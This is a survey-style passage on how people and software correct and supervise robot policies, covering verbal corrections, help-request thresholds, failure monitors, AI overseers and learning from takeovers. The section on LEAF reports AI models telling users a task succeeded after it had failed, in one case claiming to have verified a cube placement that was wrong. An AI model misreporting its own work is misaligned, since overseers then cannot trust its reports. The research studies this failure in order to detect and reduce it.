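Speaking is easier than steering a robot's arm, so several groups have tested how well spoken or written corrections work. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, a person watched one failed attempt and wrote a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converted the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. The system then added a small push to the movements chosen by the robot's policy during that window. The policy didn't change, and it completed the rest of the task alone.

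The person wrote the sentence after a failure, and the robot reused it on later attempts. The experiments therefore test whether people can diagnose an error and describe a fix, but not whether they can react in time.

On the real arm whose base the team had moved, successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 attempts in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write, far less time than recording new demonstrations and retraining the policy.

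In simulation, the corrections turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. These figures are weaker evidence than the results from the real arm, where the team applied the correction to every attempt. In simulation, the team retried only the failed attempts and didn't check how many would have succeeded on a second try without help.

The low figure for unfamiliar tasks is mostly due to the kind of error involved. A small push can fix a movement that goes to the right place but is too short or too weak. Just under a quarter of the failing instructions had this problem. A push can't redirect the arm to a different bowl or supply a missing plan. Two longer jobs, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 out of 30 with or without a correction.

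The team also had GPT-5 mini watch the failures and write corrections. It fixed none of them in up to ten tries each. Kwon and colleagues think people did better because they could judge how large the miss was and when it happened. They doubt that a stronger model alone would match people, but they tested only this small one, with simple prompts.

### Rewriting the plan

A person can fix more kinds of error with a sentence if the robot can change its plan in response. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes a program for a robot arm. The program uses ready-made functions for finding, grasping and moving objects. When an attempt fails, a person explains what to change, and the model rewrites the program and saves the lesson.

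The pasta box example comes from their study, in which a person told the robot to keep moving down until the box was touching the shelf. The model turned this correction into a routine that lowers the arm until it measures about 5 newtons of resistance, and only then opens the gripper. The person didn't have to know the shelf's height or anything about force sensors.

In the main test, an expert made up to five corrections on each of eight tasks, and the team then ran each task's final program ten times. The programs succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts, compared with 30 of 80 when a vision-language model wrote the corrections. The human corrections did not change the success rate when the robot put a banana on a plate or a block in a basket. They helped most on harder tasks, such as moving a cloth to uncover a banana and then putting the banana on a plate, where the robot succeeded in 8 of 10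 attempts, compared with 0.

Chen and colleagues also ran a study with six participants, who corrected the robot on a task with a cup and then on the pasta box. With the lessons saved from the cup, the average number of requests for help on the pasta box fell from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. The sample was small, and the saved lessons were incomplete. If the robot grasped the cup well, nobody corrected its grasp, so the robot had no lesson to use when a later grasp failed.

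### Verbal corrections in surgery

In *SRT-H* (2025), software generates the corrections. One model plans the operation in words and another moves the instruments of a standard surgical robot. Every three seconds, the planner processes recent camera images and outputs the next step, such as placing a clip. If it detects a problem, it sends the second model a correction instead. The project page gives the example "move the left gripper closer to me".

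In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the system on gallbladders from eight dead pigs, none of which it had seen in training. The robot clipped and cut the bile duct and the artery, one part of a gallbladder removal. It succeeded all eight times without human intervention, although people loaded clips and changed tools when it paused for them.

The robot made mistakes in these trials but recovered, correcting itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. In one case the clip applier reached for both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner was 95% accurate at judging whether a correction was needed, but only 70% accurate at choosing among 18 kinds of correction. A poor choice probably did little harm in most cases because the planner could issue another correction three seconds later.

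Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed one procedure in five would still complete eight in a row about 17% of the time. The robot also operated on organs outside the body, which don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

Researchers did correct the robot during its training. Krieger told Courthouse News that it sometimes announced it would cut the left artery, and they told it to place a clip instead. They could prevent the mistake because the planner put the next step into words before the instruments moved. Even a fast stop button would have been much less useful, because a supervisor who waited to see the blades close would have pressed it too late.

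Krieger also says that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and take over. Nobody had to in the eight trials, so the trials don't show how well a surgeon would notice an error or finish an operation the robot had started.

### When words are not enough

Spoken corrections are too slow for some errors. Saying "left a bit" takes about a second, during which an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre, and the software then has to interpret the phrase. The robot usually has to pause before a person can correct it by voice.

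A reusable correction also works badly when the robot fails in a different way each time. Kwon and colleagues rescued 9 of 10 failures on a task where the robot kept getting stuck at the same drawer. Their success rate was lowest for closing a drawer, where the errors varied. A person steering the arm could respond to each error as it happened.

Sometimes the robot lacks the skill to do what the person asks. Most of ARCHITECT's remaining failures were bad grasps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the ready-made grasping software. In others, the motion planner couldn't find a collision-free path. A person can suggest a different grip or route, but if the software can't produce it, someone has to guide the arm by hand or take over with a controller.

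To control a robot directly, the supervisor needs a clear view, a short delay and, for delicate work, some sense of how hard the robot is pressing. When a movement is hard to make by remote control, like curling the bag in the Siemens trial, the practical correction may be to stop the robot and do the task by hand.

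## How does a robot know when to ask for help?

A robot should ask for help when the expected harm from carrying on is greater than the harm from interrupting someone. To follow this rule, its software needs an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail, and somebody has to decide how bad a failure would be and what a supervisor's time is worth.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Let *p* be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on, *h* the chance that help would prevent the failure, *F* the cost of the failure and *I* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when:

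*p* × *h* × *F* > *I*

Suppose a badly packed box takes ten minutes to repack, a request takes one minute of the supervisor's time, and help always works. The robot should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 10%. If a failure instead takes 100 minutes to fix because something breaks, the robot should ask whenever that chance is above 1%.

In practice the software produces only a warning score, and an engineer has to choose the score at which the robot asks for help. Suppose the robot packs 1,000 boxes a day and would fail on 50 of them without help.

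| Setting | Failures caught | False alarms | Minutes answering | Minutes repacking | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Ask rarely | 25 | 19 | 44 | 250 | 294 |
| Ask sometimes | 40 | 38 | 78 | 100 | 178 |
| Ask often | 48 | 190 | 238 | 20 | 258 |

"Ask sometimes" is the cheapest setting here. At 100 minutes per failure, "ask often" would be cheapest, despite its 190 false alarms.

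The best setting also changes as the robot improves. If it fails on only 5 boxes in 1,000, "ask sometimes" catches 4 of the failures and raises about 40 false alarms. That takes 54 minutes in total, compared with 50 if the robot never asks. The monitor is as accurate as before, but about nine in ten of its alarms are now false.

### Signals of trouble

Software can estimate the chance of failure from several signals, including disagreement among policies. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains several versions of a policy, each on a different random sample of the same human demonstrations. The versions output similar movements in familiar situations but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference measures novelty.

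A familiar situation can still be risky. A robot that feeds someone moves the fork close to their mouth in much the same way every time, but it has little room for error. Hoque and colleagues therefore train another function to estimate the robot's chance of reaching its goal from its current state. Success counts for less the longer it would take. Risk is one minus this estimate, and the robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

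The software sets the thresholds according to how often a supervisor is willing to receive requests. If that is 1% of time steps, it sets each threshold so that 1% of past situations exceed it. Since either signal can trigger a request, the total could approach 2%. This method controls how often the robot asks, but it doesn't ensure that asking is worthwhile, because even a robot with an excellent policy would ask for help in its riskiest 1% of moments.

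The supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed movement is close to the supervisor's own and the risk falls below its usual middle value. This is stricter than the condition for asking, so control doesn't bounce back and forth. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as:

burden = number of handovers × (time lost in switching + time spent in control)

Ten people tried the method by looking after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The people performed 58% better than with the next best method, and the robots performed 80% better. The study was small, but it accounted for how distracting people affects their other work, which many tests of monitors leave out.

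A policy's internal features, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output, provide another signal. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFE* that when a VLA was failing, its features tended to fall in the same region, even on different tasks. In one run, the features entered this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot. The team trained a small network to compute a failure score from the features, using recordings of runs labelled only as successes or failures.

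In simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on, its better version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on average. Guessing would achieve 50%. Gu and colleagues then set the alarm threshold from successful runs, using a method that caps the false-alarm rate as long as later runs resemble those. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends the approach to conditions that have changed since training.

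The simplest signal is stalled progress. A monitor can track the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. This detects a stuck arm but misses one that keeps moving without making progress on the task, such as an arm that moves an empty gripper to a plate.

### When an alarm costs more than it saves

A monitor that predicts failures well can still be a poor guide to when to step in. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by returning to the same moment repeatedly and comparing what happened after different responses. They ran 128,340 of these continuations with two robot policies.

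In their main cost comparison, an alarm stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts again. They assume that a typical successful attempt takes time worth a tenth of a reset. Every failure in their data ran until the time limit, so stopping a doomed attempt saves only the time left. Interrupting a good attempt costs a reset and usually another attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is:

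(failures ÷ successes) × (average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm)

One policy failed about 14% of the time, so the first ratio, failures to successful runs, is 0.159. A perfect detector that stopped each of those failures at the very start would avoid about 0.23 resets per failure, while each false alarm would add about 1.24. If false alarms occurred on more than about 2.9% of good runs, the detector would therefore add more resets than it avoided. Across both policies, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

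The limit on false alarms is lower for real monitors because they miss some failures and catch others late. The stalled-progress monitor caught 88% of this policy's failures, but only at step 133 of 220 on average. That lowered its false-alarm limit to 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 did better.

In the main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. When the team deliberately weakened a policy so that it failed more often, a monitor modelled on SAFE saved a little time in three of six tests. These results depend on the assumption that a failure only wastes time. If failures can break things or hurt people, it is worth accepting many more false alarms.

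Late alarms also limit what a person can do, because by the time the robot asks for help, a quick nudge may no longer be enough. Of the 66 failures by this policy, only 14 included a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding on its own. In those 14, the last such moment typically came at step 44, long before most alarms. A short scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes let go, and backed away, raised the number from 14 to 34.

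### KnowNo, step by step

A robot may also need help before it moves, because an instruction is ambiguous. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that handles such cases.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four candidate actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
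2. The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that action.
3. Beforehand, people have labelled the correct action in 400 example scenarios. For each one, the system computes an error score, which is one minus the model's confidence in the correct action.
4. The system sorts the 400 scores and picks a threshold. For a success target of 85%, it takes the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.8.
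5. In the new scene, the system keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. These actions form the prediction set.
6. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, the robot goes ahead without asking.

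This way of setting a threshold is called conformal prediction, and Gu and colleagues use a version of it too. With a permitted error rate of ε, its guarantee is:

P(the correct action is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341 ÷ 401, just over 85%. A set of examples might be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold until the guarantee holds for 99% of possible sets. For jobs with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the step with the lowest confidence in each.

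The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. When the team replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tests, the planning success rate stayed at about 87%, but the share of scenarios that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

The guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. If the robot moves to a home where people use different words or own different bowls, the new scenarios no longer come from the same source as the examples. The model may then be confidently wrong more often than the target allows, and the method gives no warning. Even without a shift, 85% is an average, so the robot could do better than that with fruit and much worse with metal bowls.

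The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the scene description is accurate, that the robot can carry out the action, and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen tests, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. People can also answer incorrectly, as the remote agent did when asked about the school bus in Austin.

When a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, asking for help still raised its completion rate from 38% to 74% of trials. However, it asked in 92% of trials, so someone had to stay nearby. A newer language model would probably need fewer answers, though it couldn't infer a preference that nobody had expressed.

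### A monitor on a real packing task

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on physical work at Siemens. One robot arm picked up a reel and passed it to another, which put it in a tote. The monitor used the instruction and recent camera images to estimate which phase the job was in, whether something had failed, and whether the job was finished. Each check took about a fifth of a second.

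Training examples of failure are scarce because companies mostly record successful runs. The team therefore first trained the monitor on 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then on a small number of runs in which people had marked the phases and failures.

Eighteen failures occurred in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them and triggered a recovery routine that engineers had written. Thirteen of those recoveries worked, and the robots completed 35 of the 40 trials. The three missed failures and two failed recoveries would account for all five unfinished trials.

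The monitor never triggered a recovery when nothing was wrong, and at least 22 of the trials had no failure. This is encouraging, but a monitor that raised a false alarm in one out of ten such trials would still have about a 10% chance of raising none in 22. The team also didn't run the same trials without the monitor, so the retention and rescue rates are unknown.

The monitor had training examples from this task. On a harder set of recordings from four tasks, it was much better at identifying the phase than at detecting failures. Doubling the number of labelled runs to about 100 improved failure detection a lot, so a company that wants a monitor for a new job should expect to collect and label some failures. The system doesn't yet ask people for help, but Ajith and colleagues suggest using conformal methods to decide when it should.

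### Can another AI supervise?

Software that can detect a failure and choose a remedy could take over some of the supervisor's job. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra oversees a robot policy from Xiaomi in simulated kitchens.

They first examined 193 of the policy's failures and estimated that it chose the wrong target in 24% of them and lost track of its progress in 19%. In one run, it turned the knob for the wrong burner. In another, it started stirring a pot while one of two pieces of broccoli was still on the counter. A general model can often spot such mistakes from camera images. Physical failures, such as a pitcher that tipped over and fell after the robot let go, made up another 53% and are harder for the general model to fix.

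RoboHarness-Zero gives the policy the whole instruction and leaves the policy in control. About every eight seconds of simulated motion, GPT-6 Astra checks three camera views for progress on the current step. When the arm is reaching for something, it must get at least 2 cm closer to count as making progress. If the step stalls, GPT-6 Astra rewords the instruction. After two physical failures on the same step, it can steer the robot itself for a limited time before returning control to the policy.

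In one scene, the robot had to move a tool for peeling a cucumber onto a cutting board, but the peeler stayed in the drawer. GPT-6 Astra prompted the policy to place "the green-handled peeler" on the board, but the policy delivered a knife instead. GPT-6 Astra then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the policy completed the task.

Across 200 scenes, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. The system succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes where the policy had succeeded alone (90.4%), and in 37 of the 85 where it had failed (43.5%).

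Some of these changes are probably luck, because the same policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next. As a control, the team repeated the original instruction every 160 steps with no AI overseeing the robot. The policy then solved 17 of the 85 scenes it had previously failed and failed 19 of the 115 it had previously solved, for an overall success rate of 56.5%. The two rates therefore don't measure only the effect of GPT-6 Astra. The overall gain is more convincing, since the control didn't produce one.

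The same rules helped four other policies, which each gained 8 to 10 percentage points on 50 scenes. Together, the policies lost only one of their 59 successes, but their rescue rates were just 10% to 17%.

### When supervision helps

Shen and colleagues give a condition for when supervision raises the success rate. Let *b* be the policy's success rate alone, *r* the retention rate and *s* the rescue rate. With supervision, the success rate is:

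*br* + (1 − *b*)*s*

Supervision helps when this is greater than *b*. Subtracting *br* from both sides gives:

*b*(1 − *r*) < (1 − *b*)*s*

The left side is the share of all tasks that supervision spoils, and the right side is the share it rescues. In the main test these were 5.5% and 18.5%, which gives the gain of 13 percentage points. Solving for *r* gives the retention rate that supervision has to exceed:

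*r* > 1 − (1 − *b*)*s* / *b*

With the rescue rate fixed at 43.5%, the requirement gets much stricter as the policy improves:

| Success alone | Retention must exceed |
|---|---|
| 57.5% | 67.8% |
| 80% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 97.7% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

A policy that succeeds 95% of the time fails 50 tasks in 1,000. If supervision rescues 43.5% of those failures, it gains about 22 tasks, so spoiling 22 of the 950 good runs, or 2.3%, cancels the benefit. If supervision still preserved only 90.4% of the good runs, it would lower the success rate from 95% to about 88%.

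Retention might be higher for a better policy, because the overseeing model has less reason to step in when the robot rarely stalls. On single-step tasks, which the Xiaomi policy completed 82% of the time on its own, retention was 96.6%, above the required 91.5%, but three more lost successes would have erased the gain.

The condition gives every task equal weight and leaves out the time and resources that supervision takes. GPT-6 Astra received an average of 71 requests per run, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. A simulator can pause while the robot waits for an answer, but a pot on a real stove keeps heating. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for routine checks. When they tried GPT-6.1 Sol, it kept 103 successes, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, but rescued only 23 failures.

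GPT-6 Astra had more difficulty fixing problems than noticing them. It intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that failed both with and without its help, but it often couldn't get the robot to complete the next grasp or continue after control was handed back.

### Calling a person as a last resort

In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used real robots to test a system that tries to fix a failure and calls a person if it can't. A general AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, checks the scene about every ten seconds. If something is out of place, such as a ring caught on the tip of a peg, a separate recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to fix it. The model then checks the result. If the recovery failed or the robot has no suitable recovery skill, a person takes over.

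The person also takes over if the robot has stalled but the scene is intact. After two interventions in a row, the system asks for a demonstration of the whole task, so the robot doesn't keep failing the same way. One operator could look after four stations this way.

On four tasks, including packing a pencil box and stacking rings, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after the team trained the task policy on experience collected with the system. Turning on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5% (70 successes in 80 trials, up from 62). Most of the improvement came from learning, which the next section covers, and the rest came from recovery during the task.

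On one task, picking up a mahjong tile, people took over in 7 of 8 episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of 7 in the fourth. The system may still have needed help by then, because one that needed it in 30% of episodes would have about an 8% chance of completing seven without it. In a later 14-minute session with four stations, people were in control for 11% of the combined station time.

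The model typically took 4.5 seconds to decide whether to intervene, which is fast enough for a stuck ring but much too slow to stop a collision.

### Failures that the AI reports as successes

A robot's request for help depends on its software detecting that something is wrong. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 simulated tasks in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason. In one, a lock opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. In these tests, general AI models controlled the robot themselves, through software tools.

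GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate on the first attempt, at 50%. It reached 86.7% within three attempts, usually after the simulator had reset the scene, which a person would have to do in a real home. The tasks are deliberately deceptive, so these figures don't predict failure rates in ordinary work.

The strongest models' main difficulty was working out why an attempt had failed. Xie and colleagues restarted Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 after failed attempts on tasks with misleading shapes or physical properties. It succeeded 43% of the time when it was told only that the earlier attempt had failed, and 93% when it was also told the hidden cause. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 29% and 71%. A person who can see the cause could therefore help a great deal by explaining it in one sentence.

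But the robot may never ask for help. On two tasks where failures were hard to see, the models reported success after 85% of failed attempts. One task was to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Claude Opus 5.5 recorded that the gripper kept stopping early, concluded that the gripper had reached the bottom of the box, and released the cubes. The cubes were on top of the lid, but the model reported that it had verified the placement.

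Telling Claude Opus 5.5 to check every condition before finishing raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. Looking again doesn't help much if the camera can't show the lid. Xie and colleagues got better results from instructions to test assumptions with small, reversible movements and to recheck completed steps. With GPT-6.1 Sol, these instructions cut the rate of false success reports from 22% to 14%.

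Rechecking matters because robots can also undo their own work. In about a third to a half of attempts, depending on the model, a later movement disturbed a completed step. For example, closing a lid knocked blocks out of place. The models repaired all the damage in at most a third of those attempts.

### What is left for people

AI can already do much of the routine monitoring, especially for slow tasks where mistakes are visible and easy to undo. People are still needed to clarify what an instruction meant, explain causes that the cameras don't show, and fix a scene when the robot lacks the skill. They also have to decide how serious each kind of failure is, label the calibration examples, and collect new ones when the job or the place changes.

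People should also check a sample of the runs that the robot reports as successes. A supervisor who sees only the requests for help will miss failures like the cubes on the lid. Sampling can show how often such failures happen and whether the alarm threshold is too high, but it works only if the reviewers look carefully, which they sometimes fail to do.

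## How do corrections teach a robot to need less help?

Corrections show a robot what to do in the situations that its own mistakes create. Recordings of people doing the job well contain few of those situations, because a skilled person rarely gets into them.

### Why copying people goes wrong

The simplest way to train a policy, called behavioural cloning, is to record people steering the robot through a task and train the policy to copy them. A policy can copy people closely on average and still fail, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. Suppose an arm reaching for a cup drifts 1 cm to the left. Nobody in the recordings approached the cup from there, so the next movement is less reliable and may take the arm further off course.

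Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get, which two of them had proved earlier. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let *ε* be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then:

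cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil all the steps after it. Suppose *ε* is 0.001 and the robot never recovers from a mistake. On average, it then spends about 5 steps in error in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it always recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

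Some problems reach this worst case, but a robot that wipes a table can miss a spot and carry on as before.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets into:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record every situation it reaches.
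3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in separate tests.

The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poorly trained policy reaches many situations that a better one never will.

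With DAgger, the limit becomes roughly:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *uTε* + a constant

*ε* is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When *u* is small, doubling the task's length only about doubles the extra cost.

That depends mainly on whether the expert can recover quickly. An expert can easily correct an arm that has drifted 1 cm, but can't undo the damage if the arm has knocked a glass off the table. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*. The policy must also be able to copy the expert well in all the collected situations, and training must run for enough rounds. The proof also relies on a mathematically convenient measure of error, an assumption that large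 neural networks don't generally satisfy, so for modern robots the result is more of an explanation than a guarantee.

### Letting a person choose when to take over

DAgger suits an expert that is a program, such as the planner used to train a policy to play Super Mario Bros. It is awkward for people, who have to say what they would do while something else is in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a driver relies on feeling the car respond. If control switches back and forth at random, the steering seems to lag, and the driver may start to overcorrect, which gives the policy bad examples to learn from.

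In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the robot run its policy and takes over when they judge it has become unsafe. They keep full control until they have brought the robot back to safety, then return control to the policy. Training adds only these recoveries to the original demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In the first 5,000 recorded steps of testing, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The other two policies each had one collision. The DAgger policy also left the road once, and the policy trained only on demonstrations left it six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to support strong statistical conclusions. HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

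The method fails if the person takes over too late. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable for jobs where people can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), also learns from the timing of takeovers. It assumes that the robot was doing something wrong just before each one. The operator took about 2 seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, so Sirius ignores the 15 actions before each takeover. It gives human corrections half of the total weight in training, however few there are.

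Suppose corrections make up 10% of the recorded steps. The weights might then work out like this:

| Type of step | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a correction | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

In simulation, policies did best when corrections had about half the weight in training. With less weight, policies made poor use of the corrections, and with more, the training data had too little variety. After three rounds of work and retraining, Sirius policies had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The real robots fitted gears onto shafts and packed coffee pods.

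Liu and colleagues also tried limiting how many recordings Sirius kept. Throwing away the runs with the fewest corrections worked at least as well as keeping everything, which suggests that the robot learns little from another smooth run of a familiar task. But someone had to watch the robot constantly, and only one operator took part in each task.

### Learning from results as well as corrections

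Researchers now use these methods mostly as baselines for newer ones. A policy that copies corrections also copies their flaws, including the slowness of a person steering an arm by remote control. Reinforcement learning can overcome these flaws. The robot tries movements, receives a reward when the task succeeds, and learns to prefer movements that lead to rewards. A real robot starting from nothing could try for days without succeeding, so people guide it with demonstrations and corrections.

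In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains robots using human corrections. For each task, they first trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images, then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. As the robot practised, a person could take over with a hand-held controller to correct it. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the robot's recent experience, which also included the corrected steps.

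The tasks included plugging a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took 6. After training, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials of each separate task. Policies trained by imitation, mostly with HG-DAgger and the same amount of human help, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. They also took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL, which learns to finish faster because its reward is worth more the sooner it comes.

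Corrections helped with some tasks more than others. Luo and colleagues repeated three tasks with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. The robot still flipped the object every time, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled the car dashboard. For another task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, they used only demonstrations because nobody could usefully correct the whip mid-swing.

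A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still fail a few per cent of the time, and the policies learned only one short task each, in one laboratory.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied reinforcement learning to a large VLA. Their method, RECAP, comes from Physical Intelligence, the maker of π0.5, and works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
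2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. The system uses these predictions to label each action positive or negative, depending on how much it improved the robot's prospects. It labels every human correction positive.
4. The policy trains on all the actions together with their labels. At work, it always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that led to progress.

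Sirius discards the moments before a takeover, whereas RECAP can learn from them because the policy knows which actions were bad.

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour. On the two hardest jobs, making a double espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations. The final success rate was above 90% on every job except the varied laundry. Throughput also doubled for assembling cardboard boxes, but only after a second round of practice. Each round included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections.

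It isn't clear how much of this came from corrections. Throughput for folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds without any. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and reached a 97% success rate. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, while practice improves speed and finer details. People still had to label the results and reset the scene between attempts.

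### Getting more from each correction

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to avoid having a person watch each robot. The system runs several robots at once, uses a monitor to detect failures, and queues requests for help for the next free operator.

ARMADA also deals with mistakes that nobody can correct by steering the robot, such as tipping over a cup of marbles. The robot moves back to where it was before the mistake while a person puts the marbles back in the cup. The person then demonstrates the step from there. In the terms used by Ross and colleagues, resetting the scene keeps *u* small during training, but not once the robot works alone and has nobody to pick up the marbles.

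The team compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks, including hanging a mug and folding a towel. Over two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, since moving back requires extra human work. But the robots also got better at the tasks. ARMADA's success rate rose by an average of 25.9%, more than four times the gain with Sirius.

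After retraining, the policy still often misjudged how far a mug had rotated or how deep the gripper was inside a cup. Yu and colleagues think more corrections can't completely fix these errors, because the robot can't see the difference the person is responding to.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the corrections. When an operator corrected an arm that was plugging in a phone charger, the adjustments to one joint varied about three times as much as those to another. The operator probably cared about the consistent joint, while the variation in the other was mostly incidental. BEE learns this pattern from the corrections. It keeps the robot close to what people do where they are consistent, and uses reinforcement learning to find the best movement where they vary. A small added policy adjusts the output of the underlying VLA, which stays unchanged.

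BEE averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, one of them simulated. Two rival methods, RLT and DSRL, averaged 57.5% and 42.1%. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | VLA before practice | RLT | BEE | Training steps under human control with BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
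| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

For the charger and the cloth, these figures cover only the final, precise part of the job. Every method also had only 90 attempts per real task, which favours methods that learn quickly. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger. HIL-SERL, which had been perfect in its own tests, never succeeded on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it. It was learning minute-long tasks without a pretrained VLA, and 90 attempts were far too few for that.

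In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) tried to make a correction apply beyond the scene where someone gave it. The person takes over from the robot and describes the purpose of the correction, such as keeping a mug upright while placing it on a plate. A vision-language model turns that description into a rule, written as a short program that specifies when the rule applies and calculates how badly the robot is breaking it. The system checks each program against the recording, and the model revises it if the robot's behaviour before the takeover doesn't score worse than the person's correction.

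When the rule applies, the VLA proposes several movements. The system predicts where each would move the objects and chooses the one that breaks the rule least. This doesn't require retraining the VLA.

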